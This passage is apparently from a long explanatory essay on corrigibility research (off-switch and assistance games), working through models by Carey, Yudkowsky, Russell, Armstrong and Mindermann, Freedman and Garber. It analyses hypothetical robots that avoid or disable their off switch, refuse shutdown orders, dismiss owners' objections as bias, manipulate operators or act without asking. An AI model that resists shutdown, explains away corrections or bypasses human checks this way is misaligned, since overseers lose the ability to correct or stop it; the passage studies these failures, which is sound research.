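The benefit disappears if the robot can carry out the risky plan by a route that avoids the switch. The faulty robot knows that its code will force it to obey a shutdown order, and it thinks the human would give one only by mistake. It puts the chance of such a mistake at under 1%, but it still avoids the switch because the detour has no downside and removes that small risk. The loss of 50 in 5% of games then returns.

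### Two attempted repairs

One fix is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, so that it has no reason to avoid the off switch. But a robot with a correct model gets the same reward, so it shuts down when it should be working, and the human gets 0 from both robots.

The other repair is indifference. In Carey's simplest version, the payment for shutting down equals what the robot expects to earn by carrying on once it has reached the point where the switch works. It then has no reason to fear the switch, and whether it takes the detour depends on trifles:

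| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when θ is 1 | Expected value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | Carries out the risky plan | Negative |
| Switch, but the robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a detour | Takes the detour | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as the sound robot also does | 0 |
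| The same, with indifference and a detour that costs slightly more | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, with indifference and a detour that pays slightly more | Takes the detour | Negative |

Carey thinks a slight gain from the detour is as realistic as a slight cost, because the robot might find another use for the parts or computing power that the switch takes up. The same games also describe a robot that can remove its shutdown components, so they again show that an indifferent robot has no reason to preserve its switch.

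A more refined version could adjust the reward so that the robot was always indifferent between keeping the switch and avoiding it. Its choice would then often be undefined. Designers could break ties by having the robot do what the human says, but the robot would be indifferent whenever it had the option of shutting down, so it would never act on its own judgement. Carey does not solve this problem.

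If the disaster lost the human 28 instead of 50, the original game would still be worth slightly more than 0 to the human, even with no switch. The argument therefore concerns faults that are unlikely but very harmful, which are the faults a switch is for. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as a wrong sign, and that a wrong discount rate would cause related ones. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues don't rule any of this out, because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. In these games the posterior is wrong, and more orders don't make it more accurate.

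### A fault that the burn-in test misses

Milli and colleagues' burn-in test was meant to detect a robot with a bad model by comparing its predictions with the human's first orders. Carey describes a robot with a bad model that passes the test perfectly. The human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action, so its prediction that she will choose that action is always correct. When the robot later acts, it performs the worse version every time. If the better version is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order even though it passed the test.

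A person watching this robot would soon notice a problem, but the test doesn't use her observations because it checks the robot's model using the robot's own way of classifying actions.

### Fully updated deference

Carey's faulty robot starts with a mistake that no order can correct, but a robot without a bug can end up in a similar position after it has learned a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known proponent of this argument. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, works through a case with three possible goals.

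Suppose that a robot is redoing a garden and thinks that its owner wants a lawn, a vegetable plot or a pond, each with equal probability. It starts on the lawn, and she runs for the off switch. The robot concludes that she doesn't want a lawn and that the other two are equally likely. Say that the right garden is worth 10 to her if the robot makes it and 6 if she has to make it herself, and that the wrong one is worth 0. The robot compares its options:

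| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the lawn | 0 |
| Guess between vegetables and a pond | 5 |
| Make half of each | 4 |
| Shut down and leave the garden to her | 6 |
| Refuse to shut down, find out what she wants, then make it | 9 |

Without the last row, the robot shuts down willingly because she knows what she wants, even though she is a worse gardener. This reasoning makes uncertainty look like a route to corrigibility, but the robot can learn what she wants, and then it has no further reason to defer to her. Staying on is the best option even if finding out delays the work and loses 1 point. The robot can predict this, so it resists the switch while it is still unsure.

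Even a robot that is still uncertain acts as if it had one fixed goal if no further evidence could settle its remaining doubt, as the robot with the box of papers did when it had nothing more to learn.

Arbital explains why a robot that believes it can't learn its owner's wishes by watching her wouldn't defer to her. The robot defers only if it expects her actions to depend on what she wants, and in that case it can learn from them. If she would do the same thing whatever she wanted, because that thing serves all the possible goals fairly well, the robot can probably find something that serves them all even better, so it has no reason to defer.

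The same incentive applies to the robot's learning rule. If its programmers notice that it is heading for the wrong conclusion and try to change the rule, it will judge the change by the conclusion it expects to reach under the current rule. The programmers would need a robot that believes its reasoning about its goals will go wrong even after it has taken that belief into account. Arbital compares this to a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses, but nobody has turned the comparison into a design.

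### When full updating is harmless

If the owner does want vegetables or a pond, the robot's refusal to shut down gets her a garden worth 9 to her instead of 6. Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a robot in an assistance game always shuts down when it should. The robot must know the human's preferences and everything she has observed, and it must control its own shutdown. The human must never ask for a shutdown unnecessarily. Such a robot is certain of her preferences and still shuts down at the right times, because it works out for itself when shutting down is best.

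Now suppose that she wants the garden left as it is, and that the robot assigns this zero probability. When she runs for the switch, the robot takes it as evidence against the lawn. Anything she does after that can only shift its belief between vegetables and a pond. It may refuse to shut down so that it can learn what she wants, study her for months, and then dig a pond that she hates. From its own point of view, this robot is in the same position as the harmless one, since it has learned all it expects to learn, has a plan that it thinks she wants, and doesn't change its mind when she protests.

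*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, records a short exchange in which Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely the harmful case is. Russell replies that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a prior probability of zero. Even then, he argues, the robot might settle on a goal very close to the true one. If that goal still gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be far better off than without the robot's help. He also sees little wrong with a robot that stays on just to watch, if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the off-switch argument applies to watching too, and the robot should ask first.

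Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to end up very far from human values. A rule that did work would produce a robot that didn't need correcting, but people still couldn't correct it.

Alexander does not decide between Russell and Yudkowsky. He says that Yudkowsky is right if the robot can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise.

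Russell's 99.9% measures how good the outcome is, and a nearly right specification won't necessarily produce a nearly right outcome. Carey's two reward functions differ by a single sign, and one of them leads to a loss of 50. It is an open question whether small errors in a learned goal usually have small effects, and the exchange contains no evidence either way.

### Preferences and irrationality look the same from outside

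A prior that includes the truth is useful only if the robot can then identify the truth from evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone is not enough evidence, even if the robot knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

A person's behaviour can be explained by a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, with all her biases and mistakes included. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p applied to R yields exactly what she does. The robot sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible, since a planner can output her behaviour whatever R is. A customer who always orders the quiet hotel might love quiet and choose well, but she might equally love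 noise and always choose the worst option for herself, or want nothing and order out of habit.

If the robot has no grounds for preferring one pair to another, it can't limit the damage by acting cautiously. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Whatever the robot does, at least one reward function it can't rule out would give it at least half the maximum possible regret.

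Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find that the wrong explanations do well. Any compatible pair is enough to reconstruct the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. These three are hardly more complicated than it is:

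- she wants nothing, and her behaviour is fixed;
- she wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds;
- she wants, at every moment, to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

A sensible account of a human is probably much longer. It has to include how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step, that the sensible account is longer, but do not prove it. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is very short.

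The most troubling rival pair doesn't depend on that step. It reverses both parts of the sensible pair, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans in the opposite way. It predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. In the formula for the noisily rational human, her choices depend only on U/β, which stays the same if U and β both change sign. The robot can learn this ratio from her choices, but it can't learn from them that β is positive, meaning that she tends to choose what is good for her. All the models in the earlier sections that use this formula assume that β is positive.

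Collecting more unusual kinds of evidence doesn't help much in working out what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have been convinced by his confidence that he holds the better cards. Her choice fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. An observer could look inside her head for the calculation she used, but would need to know which part of the brain represents "my chance of winning".

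People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions. A robot can't learn some of these from observation, so its designers have to supply them. The result doesn't rule out robots learning what people want, but if the designers supply wrong assumptions, the robot's observations won't reveal the error.

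### Explaining away an order to stop

A robot that allows for human bias can use it to dismiss an objection. Take the box of old papers again, with a robot that is 90% sure they are rubbish. Throwing them out is worth 4 to the owner if they are and −10 if they aren't. The robot also considers two kinds of owner. An ordinary owner stops 95% of harmful clear-outs and 5% of good ones. A hoarder stops 95% of both. From what it has seen of her cluttered house, the robot is 70% sure that this owner is a hoarder. She tells it to stop, and if it hesitates she tells it again:

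| Orders to stop | Chance that she needs the papers | Chance that she is a hoarder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 70% |
| One | 13.4% | 94% |
| Two | 13.7% | 96% |
| Any number | At most 13.7% | At most 96% |

The robot would keep the papers only if the chance that she needs them rose above about 29%, and that chance never gets so high, however often she objects. The robot mainly concludes from her orders that she is a hoarder, so it gives her later orders even less weight. In the off-switch game, the same robot would have a Δ of about −1.5, so it would throw the papers out without giving her a chance to switch it off.

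The robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and if 70% is a fair estimate, it is serving her well on average. But its behavior depends on that estimate. If the robot had started at 20%, her first order would have raised the chance that she needs the papers to 31%, and it would have stopped. If it got the 70% from a poor theory of why houses are cluttered, nothing she says about the papers can correct the error.

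In a gentler example from Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, a robot is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it decides that she is biased against admitting she likes such a plain flavor.

A robot with this view of people may have reason to do more than ignore them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can change how a person behaves, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. If her own choices earn less reward than perfect choices would, the robot gains by turning her into someone who chooses perfectly. They present this as the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument that a good robot shouldn't always obey an irrational human, because the same reasoning would lead the robot to take control away from her. Their model gives no weight to her right to run her own life, a gap they acknowledge.

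### Replies

Defenders of the uncertainty approach rightly point out that any method fails if people build it wrongly. Hard-coded shutdown also failed in Carey's games once the robot could get round it. But this doesn't answer Carey's main complaint, which is that too much has to be right for the approach to work. People use a shutdown button after everything else has gone wrong. If the robot obeys the button only when its reward function, its prior and its list of possible actions are all sound, the button will fail in just the cases it is for. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small part that engineers can check separately. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, makes the same case for extra lines of defence even when a robot learns its goals.

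Another reply is to give the robot more possibilities to consider, both about what people want and about how they err. This solves the garden problem, since a robot that thought "leave it alone" was possible could learn it from the owner's protests. It also helps with some mistakes about people. Carey and Everitt describe a robot that can manipulate its operator, which changes how she reports her preferences. The robot has two models of how her reports would change. Leaving her alone and obeying is worth 2/3 whichever model is true. A robot that is confident in the right model can do better by manipulating her and correcting for the distortion, but if it is confident in the wrong one, the result is −2/3. A robot that thought the models equally likely would therefore obey, unless successful manipulation was worth more than 2, or three times as much as obedience.

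Carey calls exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which can be wrong too. A wider range of hypotheses also makes errors harder to notice. This limits the method described earlier, in which robots learn less from corrections that their features explain badly. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a robot with many hypotheses is more likely to find one that fits any single correction fairly well, and to mistake the remaining gap for noise. Revealing the problem then takes a lot of varied feedback.

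A wider range also can't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because behaviour can't separate a sensible pair from its mirror image. Considering both pairs doesn't make the robot cautious either. Suppose it gives 90% probability to the sensible pair, whose reward function is R, and 10% to the reversed pair, whose reward function is −R. The average is 0.9R − 0.1R = 0.8R, which ranks all actions exactly as R does, so the robot acts as if it had no doubt. If it gave the reversed pair 90%, it would just as consistently do the opposite of what she wants.

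Gleave replies that he doubts strict corrigibility is attainable, or that people would want it, since a strictly corrigible assistant might ask for approval before every minor action. He prefers a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, so long as its uncertainty is calibrated. In his view, assistance games are meant to get people what they want, while corrigibility is meant to keep the robot from doing the wrong thing even when its model is mistaken. He thinks practical systems need some of both and that no good theory yet combines them.

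This is a good answer to the criticism that assistance games don't produce perfect deference. But a robot could do minor tasks without asking and still stop at once when told to, so the nuisance of constant questions is not an argument against a working off switch. Gleave's condition about calibration also leaves out the hard case. The robot that was 70% sure its owner was a hoarder isn't really unsure about the papers, so it doesn't ask for her approval.

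## Repeated decisions and questions that cost something

In the off-switch game, the robot makes only one decision and can ask the human without penalty. A household robot makes decisions all day, and answering its questions takes up its owner's time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* relaxes these two assumptions and a third, that the human never errs, one at a time. Each change can make the optimal robot refuse correction. Rachel Freedman, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote most of the post, with advice from Gleave.

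### A hundred rounds

In each round of the post's longer game, the robot can act, propose an action, switch itself off or do nothing. Switching off ends the game, while doing nothing just leads to the next round. The owner can tell the robot to switch off but can't force it to. The robot and the owner both want the highest total reward over all the rounds.

Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions. Action a is worth −1 to the owner each time the robot performs it, and action b is worth 1. The robot knows neither value. It proposes a in the first round, and the owner tells it to switch off. If this were the only round, the robot would have no reason to refuse, because it now knows that a would not benefit her.

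With 99 rounds left, the robot has something to lose by switching off. Say it thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. It can do nothing for the rest of the first round, propose b in the second, and keep doing b if she approves. This is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average, while switching off is worth 0. Even a tiny chance that b is good gives the robot a reason to stay on, because asking does no harm and she will turn b down if it is bad.

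Staying on is rational, and the owner ends up with 99 instead of 0. But the robot is still refusing correction, because she told it to switch off and it didn't. If she could unplug the robot, it would have the same reason to stop her from reaching the plug.

An obedient robot would leave her with two bad options. Telling it to switch off would lose her 99 rounds of b, but allowing a would teach the robot that she likes a. This happens because "off" has to mean both "don't do this" and "stop altogether". The robot does best by assuming she means only "don't do this".

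### Telling the robot to stay on

The post's solution is to give the owner a third response, "wait", which tells the robot to stay on without carrying out the proposal. She says "wait" if action a is bad but some other action is good, and "off" only if nothing the robot could do would help. If she says "off", the robot can conclude that action b isn't worth proposing either, so it has no reason to stay on.

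Other models separate the two meanings differently. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), "off" cancels only the current round, so the human can reject an action without losing the robot's later help, but she cannot shut it down permanently. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets her either replace the proposed action with another or shut the system down permanently.

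The third response works only if the owner knows the value of everything the robot might do later, including things it hasn't proposed. If the robot thinks it could find a useful task she has never considered, it learns nothing about that task when she chooses "off".

She also has to choose the right response every time. Suppose she says "off" by mistake in 1% of the cases where she should say "wait". After hearing "off", the robot still assigns a probability of about 1% to b being good. With 99 rounds left, staying on to propose b is worth about 0.98, assuming she answers correctly the second time. If questions cost nothing, the robot would therefore ignore her. If a question cost 1, the robot would switch off with 99 rounds left but stay on with 10,000 left. A robot that expects to do more future work needs less doubt about a shutdown order to disobey it.

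### Mistakes over many rounds

If the human errs too often in the one-round game, a robot may act without asking. Over many rounds, a much lower error rate can lead the robot to do the same, because one mistake can affect every later round.

The booking assistant thinks a hotel is worth anywhere from −40 to 60 to its owner. Asking her first is worth 18, and booking at once is worth 10. Suppose the assistant's later work is worth 1,000 to her, but 1% of the time she responds to a question by switching it off for good, whatever she thinks of the hotel. The rest of the time she answers correctly, and the assistant stays in service even if she rejects the hotel. Asking is then worth 0.99 × 1,018 = 1,007.82 and booking at once is worth 1,010, so the assistant books without asking. It would ask only if the chance of a mistaken shutdown were below about 0.8%. With no later work to lose, a 1% chance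 would lower the value of asking by only 0.18, and the assistant would still ask.

Designers can't safely avoid this by making the robot believe that its owner never errs. Such a robot would defer, but it would also treat her mistakes as correct. If she wrongly approved action a in the first round, the robot would conclude that a was good and might repeat it in all 100 rounds, so that she lost 100 instead of 1.

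Mistakes are also likely to become more common, because plans that cover many rounds are hard to judge. The post reduces the repeated game to a single round in which the robot proposes a conditional plan, which specifies what it will do after each possible answer, and the owner accepts or rejects the whole plan. For example, the plan might be to propose a, do it if the owner agrees, and otherwise propose b. The owner then has to evaluate up to 100 rounds of actions and answers at once.

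According to the post, people will make more mistakes as plans get longer, but it doesn't measure how many. For a rough estimate, suppose the owner judges each step correctly 99% of the time and one misjudged step is enough to make her wrong about the whole plan. She is then right about 90% of ten-step plans but only 37% of hundred-step plans. If the robot's uncertainty about a plan is like its uncertainty about the hotel, it defers to her only when she is right more than 69% of the time, so it stops deferring once a plan has more than 36 steps. This probably overstates the problem, since some mistakes wouldn't change her verdict.

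### Asking about small steps

The post suggests that the owner approve only plans in which the robot asks before each step. She can check that a plan has this property without working out all its consequences. If each step is simple enough for her to judge reliably, the robot again has a reason to defer. The drawback is that the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of steps.

A commenter on the post doubts that people can safely judge small steps. If a robot asked permission for each bit it sent over the internet, people would have no idea what they were approving. The same problem could arise at home if an owner let her robot unlock the back door for the gardener and, an hour later, let it go out to collect the shopping. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they leave the house empty and unlocked, which she never agreed to.

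Freedman shares this concern and adds that it is unclear what counts as one step. The original assistance-game paper treats making paperclips as a single action, but a designer could choose a larger action, such as building and running a paperclip factory, or a smaller one, such as bending a piece of wire. Freedman considers the choice of scale an unsolved problem for reward learning in general. A step has to be small enough for a person to understand but large enough to have visible consequences, and some tasks may have no steps of that size.

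### The price of a question

Let c be the cost of one question, including the owner's time and effort and any delay. The robot shares her reward, so it counts this cost and asks only if the incentive to defer, Δ, is greater than c.

For the hotel, Δ is 8, so the assistant asks only if c is below 8. The limit is lower if the owner makes mistakes or the assistant is more confident:

| Assistant's belief about U | Owner's accuracy | The assistant asks if |
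|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 100% | c is below 8 |
| −40 to 60 | 90% | c is below 5.4 |
| −40 to 60 | 75% | c is below 1.5 |
| −10 to 90 | 100% | c is below 0.5 |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | Never, even if the question is free |

Repetition can make a question more valuable. If the owner will stay at the same hotel on ten trips and her tastes don't change, one answer settles all ten bookings. That answer is worth 80, so the assistant should ask at the start even if c is 79. If each trip involves a different hotel and the assistant can't use her answer about one to predict her preferences about another, each question is worth asking only if c is below 8. A robot that learns from its owner's answers should therefore ask more at first and less later.

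Tong separates the cost of the robot's question from the cost of the human's oversight, which applies only if the robot asks and she decides to oversee. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot has found that a fast grasp would topple a loaded rack. The grasp would be worth −840 on average to one type of operator, but the robot doesn't know whether its operator is that type. A question costs 100 and oversight is free. If that type of operator would respond by stopping the grasp, the robot should ask when it puts the chance of facing one above 100/840, or about 12%.

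People also spend effort on teaching a robot before it proposes anything. Benavoli and colleagues first assume that sending messages takes the human no effort, then discuss how the best strategy would change if it did. An owner who compares 8 risotto recipes instead of 30 saves effort, but she usually leaves the robot less sure of her taste, so it has more reason to ask before it cooks.

For most small actions, asking isn't worthwhile. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of a robot that asks whether it should switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Suppose the owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of minding each such action, and the action is worth −5 to her if she does. The expected downside is 0.005 per action. If each question is worth −0.1 to her, asking about 100 of these actions loses her 10 and prevents an expected loss of at most 0.5. The robot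 should still ask about the box of old papers, where the expected downside is 2.

### Acting unasked but stopping when told

By the off-switch game's definition, a robot that picks up a mug without asking isn't corrigible, because it prefers acting at once to waiting. But it may still leave its switch alone and stop as soon as its owner tells it to. The post treats this as a borderline case, in which the robot isn't clearly corrigible but may be more useful than one that constantly asks.

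The off-switch game can't settle the matter because it has a single move for every way of bypassing the human, so acting before she notices has the same payoff as disabling the switch. The two differ once actions take time. An owner can still interrupt a robot that has started to clear the table, but not one that has cut the wire to its switch.

The robot with the mug arguably accepts correction in the ordinary sense, since it lets people stop it. That protects the owner only if she is watching and can intervene before the harm is done. She can stop a robot carrying her papers to the bin, but not one that has already burned them. When the robot acts without asking, she also has to spend effort watching it instead of answering its questions.

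Overman and Bayati study a stricter case. In each round of their game, the robot chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can correct the robot only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee. They use this rule to represent settings where forcing the robot to stop would be infeasible or too costly, so safety depends on its willingness to ask. They make the choices simultaneous because people can't always watch every decision, and because an agent has to be willing to act without permission to be practically useful in automation.

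They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that gains by acting instead of asking doesn't make the human worse off. One condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that when either player changes strategy, that player's value changes by the same amount as a single function common to both. The human's value also includes a part that depends on the robot's strategy, so the proof needs a further assumption that asking is a burden. If a designer gives both players the same reward, the guarantee holds automatically, since a gain for one is a gain for the other. Either way, the guarantee covers only the harms that the human's reward in the game includes.

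Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a grid world where a robot's fixed route ran through lava. The simulated human didn't know the robot's goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. Through trial and error, the robot learned to ask near lava and the human learned to oversee there, after which the robot reached its goal without entering the lava. In a second test, two language models played the robot and the human in tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They learned to ask and oversee mainly at risky points, which reduced safety violations. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a human overseer would learn when to oversee.

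*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. When its robots fail the strict test, they typically pause to gather information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to take the action the human rejected. In the 100-round game, for example, the robot ignores the order to switch off but doesn't take action a. The post calls for research on how to define such near-corrigible behaviour and how much harm it could still allow.

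The commenter who questioned small steps also doubts that robots in assistance games are nearly corrigible, because people can correct such a robot's beliefs about its goal but not necessarily the way it forms those beliefs. Freedman replies that the claim of near-corrigibility applies only to some of the behaviour in the post, not to optimal robots in assistance games generally.

Pausing is harmless in the post's game because doing nothing is worth 0. But if the owner wants the robot off because its battery is overheating, a robot that stands still and waits for more information is dangerous.

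### When the robot can learn elsewhere

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to later work. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. They warned that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself whether to act.

Suppose the booking assistant's owner is right about hotels 75% of the time. Asking her is worth 0.75 × 18 − 0.25 × 8 = 11.5. Reading her travel diary would give the assistant the right answer 95% of the time, which is worth 16.7. But if the assistant leaves the off switch alone and there is a 20% chance that she will switch it off before it finishes, regardless of the hotel's value, reading the diary is worth only 13.4. Disabling the switch first would therefore gain the assistant 3.3.

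If the owner never errs and questions are free, the diary gives the assistant no such reason in a one-round game, because asking her is worth 18 and no other source can improve on that. With more rounds, a robot may have such a reason even if its owner never errs. If she can say only "yes" or "off", the robot can learn more by staying on after she says "off", as it does when it goes on to propose b.

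## Information the human lacks, and several robots at once

In the off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth to her, so the robot has nothing to tell her. Real assistants often know things their users don't. An assistant that has checked some code may know which computers the code will crash, while the user knows only which computer she has.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, allow each side to know something that the other doesn't. Their one-round game adds two steps before the robot chooses whether to act, switch itself off or wait:

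1. Chance picks a state of the world, which fixes the value of the action.
2. The human and the robot each observe something about the state. Neither sees what the other observed.

The human and the robot receive the same payoff, asking a question doesn't lower it, and both know the rules and probabilities. Here, the human is perfectly rational only in the sense that she makes the best choice given what she knows. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies, one for her and one for the robot, that gives the highest average payoff.

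### Deleting files

In the paper's main example, a user wants her assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unused is worth 0, and running it is worth:

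| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, agreeing is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, agreeing is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 3 or −1, and modern code is worth 0 (she refuses on 1.0) or 5 (she agrees on 2.0). The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies has an average as high. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

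The original proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relies on the human allowing the action exactly when U, its true value, is 0 or more, which makes waiting worth the whole expected upside. The proof fails when the human has only partial information, because she can respond only to the average of U given what she sees, and this can be positive when U is negative. With legacy code, she refuses when U is 3 and agrees when U is −1, so she is wrong both times. Waiting is worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1, so the incentive to defer, Δ, is −1.5. If she could see U, Δ would be 0.5. With modern code, her choices happen to be right both times, and Δ is 2.5.

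Refusing to defer raises the user's average payoff here from 1 to 1.75, but only if the assistant is right about what she can see. If she can read the code, always asking gives her an average payoff of 2, so an assistant that runs legacy code without asking loses her 0.25 on average.

### When deference returns

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal for the robot if its observation adds nothing about the state to what the human already observes. The human doesn't have to know the full state, as long as the robot has no useful information that she lacks. Garber and colleagues point out that the original off-switch game meets this condition because only the robot lacks information in it. In the opposite case, where the human's observation adds nothing to the robot's, never waiting is optimal.

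In the file example, the payoff can reach its maximum of 2 if the user reads the code and decides every time, or if the assistant looks up her operating system and never asks. Because the payoffs are equal, the model gives no reason to prefer the arrangement that leaves her in control. A designer who wants her to have control in case the assistant's beliefs are wrong has to add that reason from outside the model.

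Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant of the example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. She agrees to run the code on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the assistant does best to ask her about both types of code. The average payoff is 1. If she can see the full version number, she also agrees on 1.1, which is right for type B but wrong for type A. The assistant now does best to run type A without asking, and the average rises to 1.33. If it had kept asking about both types, the average would have been 1.17, so about half of the gain comes from her extra information and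 the rest from the assistant running type A without asking.

Limiting a robot's information to make it more deferential can also make it less deferential and lower the payoff. In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks her unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67. Acting without asking in the other cases is still the best it can do for her with the information it has.

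Garber and colleagues explain that new information makes new combinations of outcomes possible, and the best of these may require the robot to wait more or less than before. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Why a few messages can reduce deference

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user what it knows. Since both want the same outcome, it has no reason to lie. In the file example, it needs only two messages, "legacy" and "modern". It can then ask every time, and she always decides correctly. In general, always waiting is optimal if the robot can send at least as many different messages as there are observations it could make.

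With fewer messages than that, communication can reduce deference. Suppose the assistant has one of three types of code and the user has one of four computers, with all twelve combinations equally likely:

| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Computer 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This is the paper's example with the payoffs rescaled and one of them raised from 1 to 1.5. (In the printed version, an assistant with two messages can do equally well by always asking, so the example does not quite prove the claim. The change breaks the tie.) The best strategy depends on how many messages the assistant can choose from:

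| Possible messages | Best strategy for the assistant | Average payoff | Best average if it always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always ask | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Two | Ask about X and Y, run Z at once | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Three | Always ask | 3.46 | 3.46 |

Without messages, the user can safely agree only on computer 4. With two messages, the assistant can tell her whether the code is X or Y, which is the most important distinction because the wrong one is worth −10. If the assistant also asked about Z, Z would have to share a message with X or Y, and the user would no longer know exactly which code she was approving. Running Z without asking avoids this ambiguity. With a third message, the assistant could ask about Z without creating it.

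The user gains from each extra message, and with two messages she gains a further 0.04 because the assistant doesn't ask about Z. By the same reasoning, if X and Y are rare but their stakes are correspondingly higher, the assistant asks about almost nothing.

Restricting what the human can tell the robot doesn't reliably make it more deferential either. In another of the paper's examples, the robot waits 40% of the time when the human can send it one of two messages, but only 20% of the time when she can't send any. Removing the messages also lowers her average payoff from 1.3 to 1.

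Even when the robot can't send separate messages, its questions can give the human information. In the first file example, a user who knows the best strategy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. But finding the optimal pair of strategies can be computationally hard, and people may not reason this way, so Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the question implies. The unexpected effects on deference still occur with this human, and giving her more information can lower her payoff. In one example she averages 1/3 with full information about her own situation and 1/2 with less, because the extra detail leads her to refuse an action that the robot would have proposed only when it was safe. A robot that could choose what she sees might therefore have an incentive to show her less.

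By the model's measure, the human benefits from being kept ignorant. Garber and colleagues warn that the shared payoff may not represent everything a person cares about, so she may not want a strategy that maximizes it. If she objects to an assistant that hides things from her or runs code without permission, the payoff function would need to include those objections.

### Two robots under one human

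Agrawal and colleagues again assume that the human knows the true values, but she now oversees several robots. Each robot has its own action and chooses whether to act, wait or switch off. The robots choose at the same time and can't communicate.

With two robots, let u₁ be the value if only Robot 1 acts, u₂ the value if only Robot 2 acts, and f(u₁, u₂) the value if both do. If both wait, the human chooses among four outcomes: both actions, either one alone, or neither. If Robot 1 acts and Robot 2 waits, she decides only whether Robot 2 also acts. She is noisily rational, so the probability that she picks an outcome of value v is proportional to exp(v/β). The human and both robots receive the same payoff, but the robots may have different beliefs about it.

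A robot is individually corrigible if it would be corrigible on its own, with all the other robots switched off. The definition for a group uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no robot would gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if

- it is an equilibrium for all the robots to wait, and
- in every equilibrium, each robot finds waiting at least as good as its other options.

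(The paper considers only equilibria in which robots don't randomize.)

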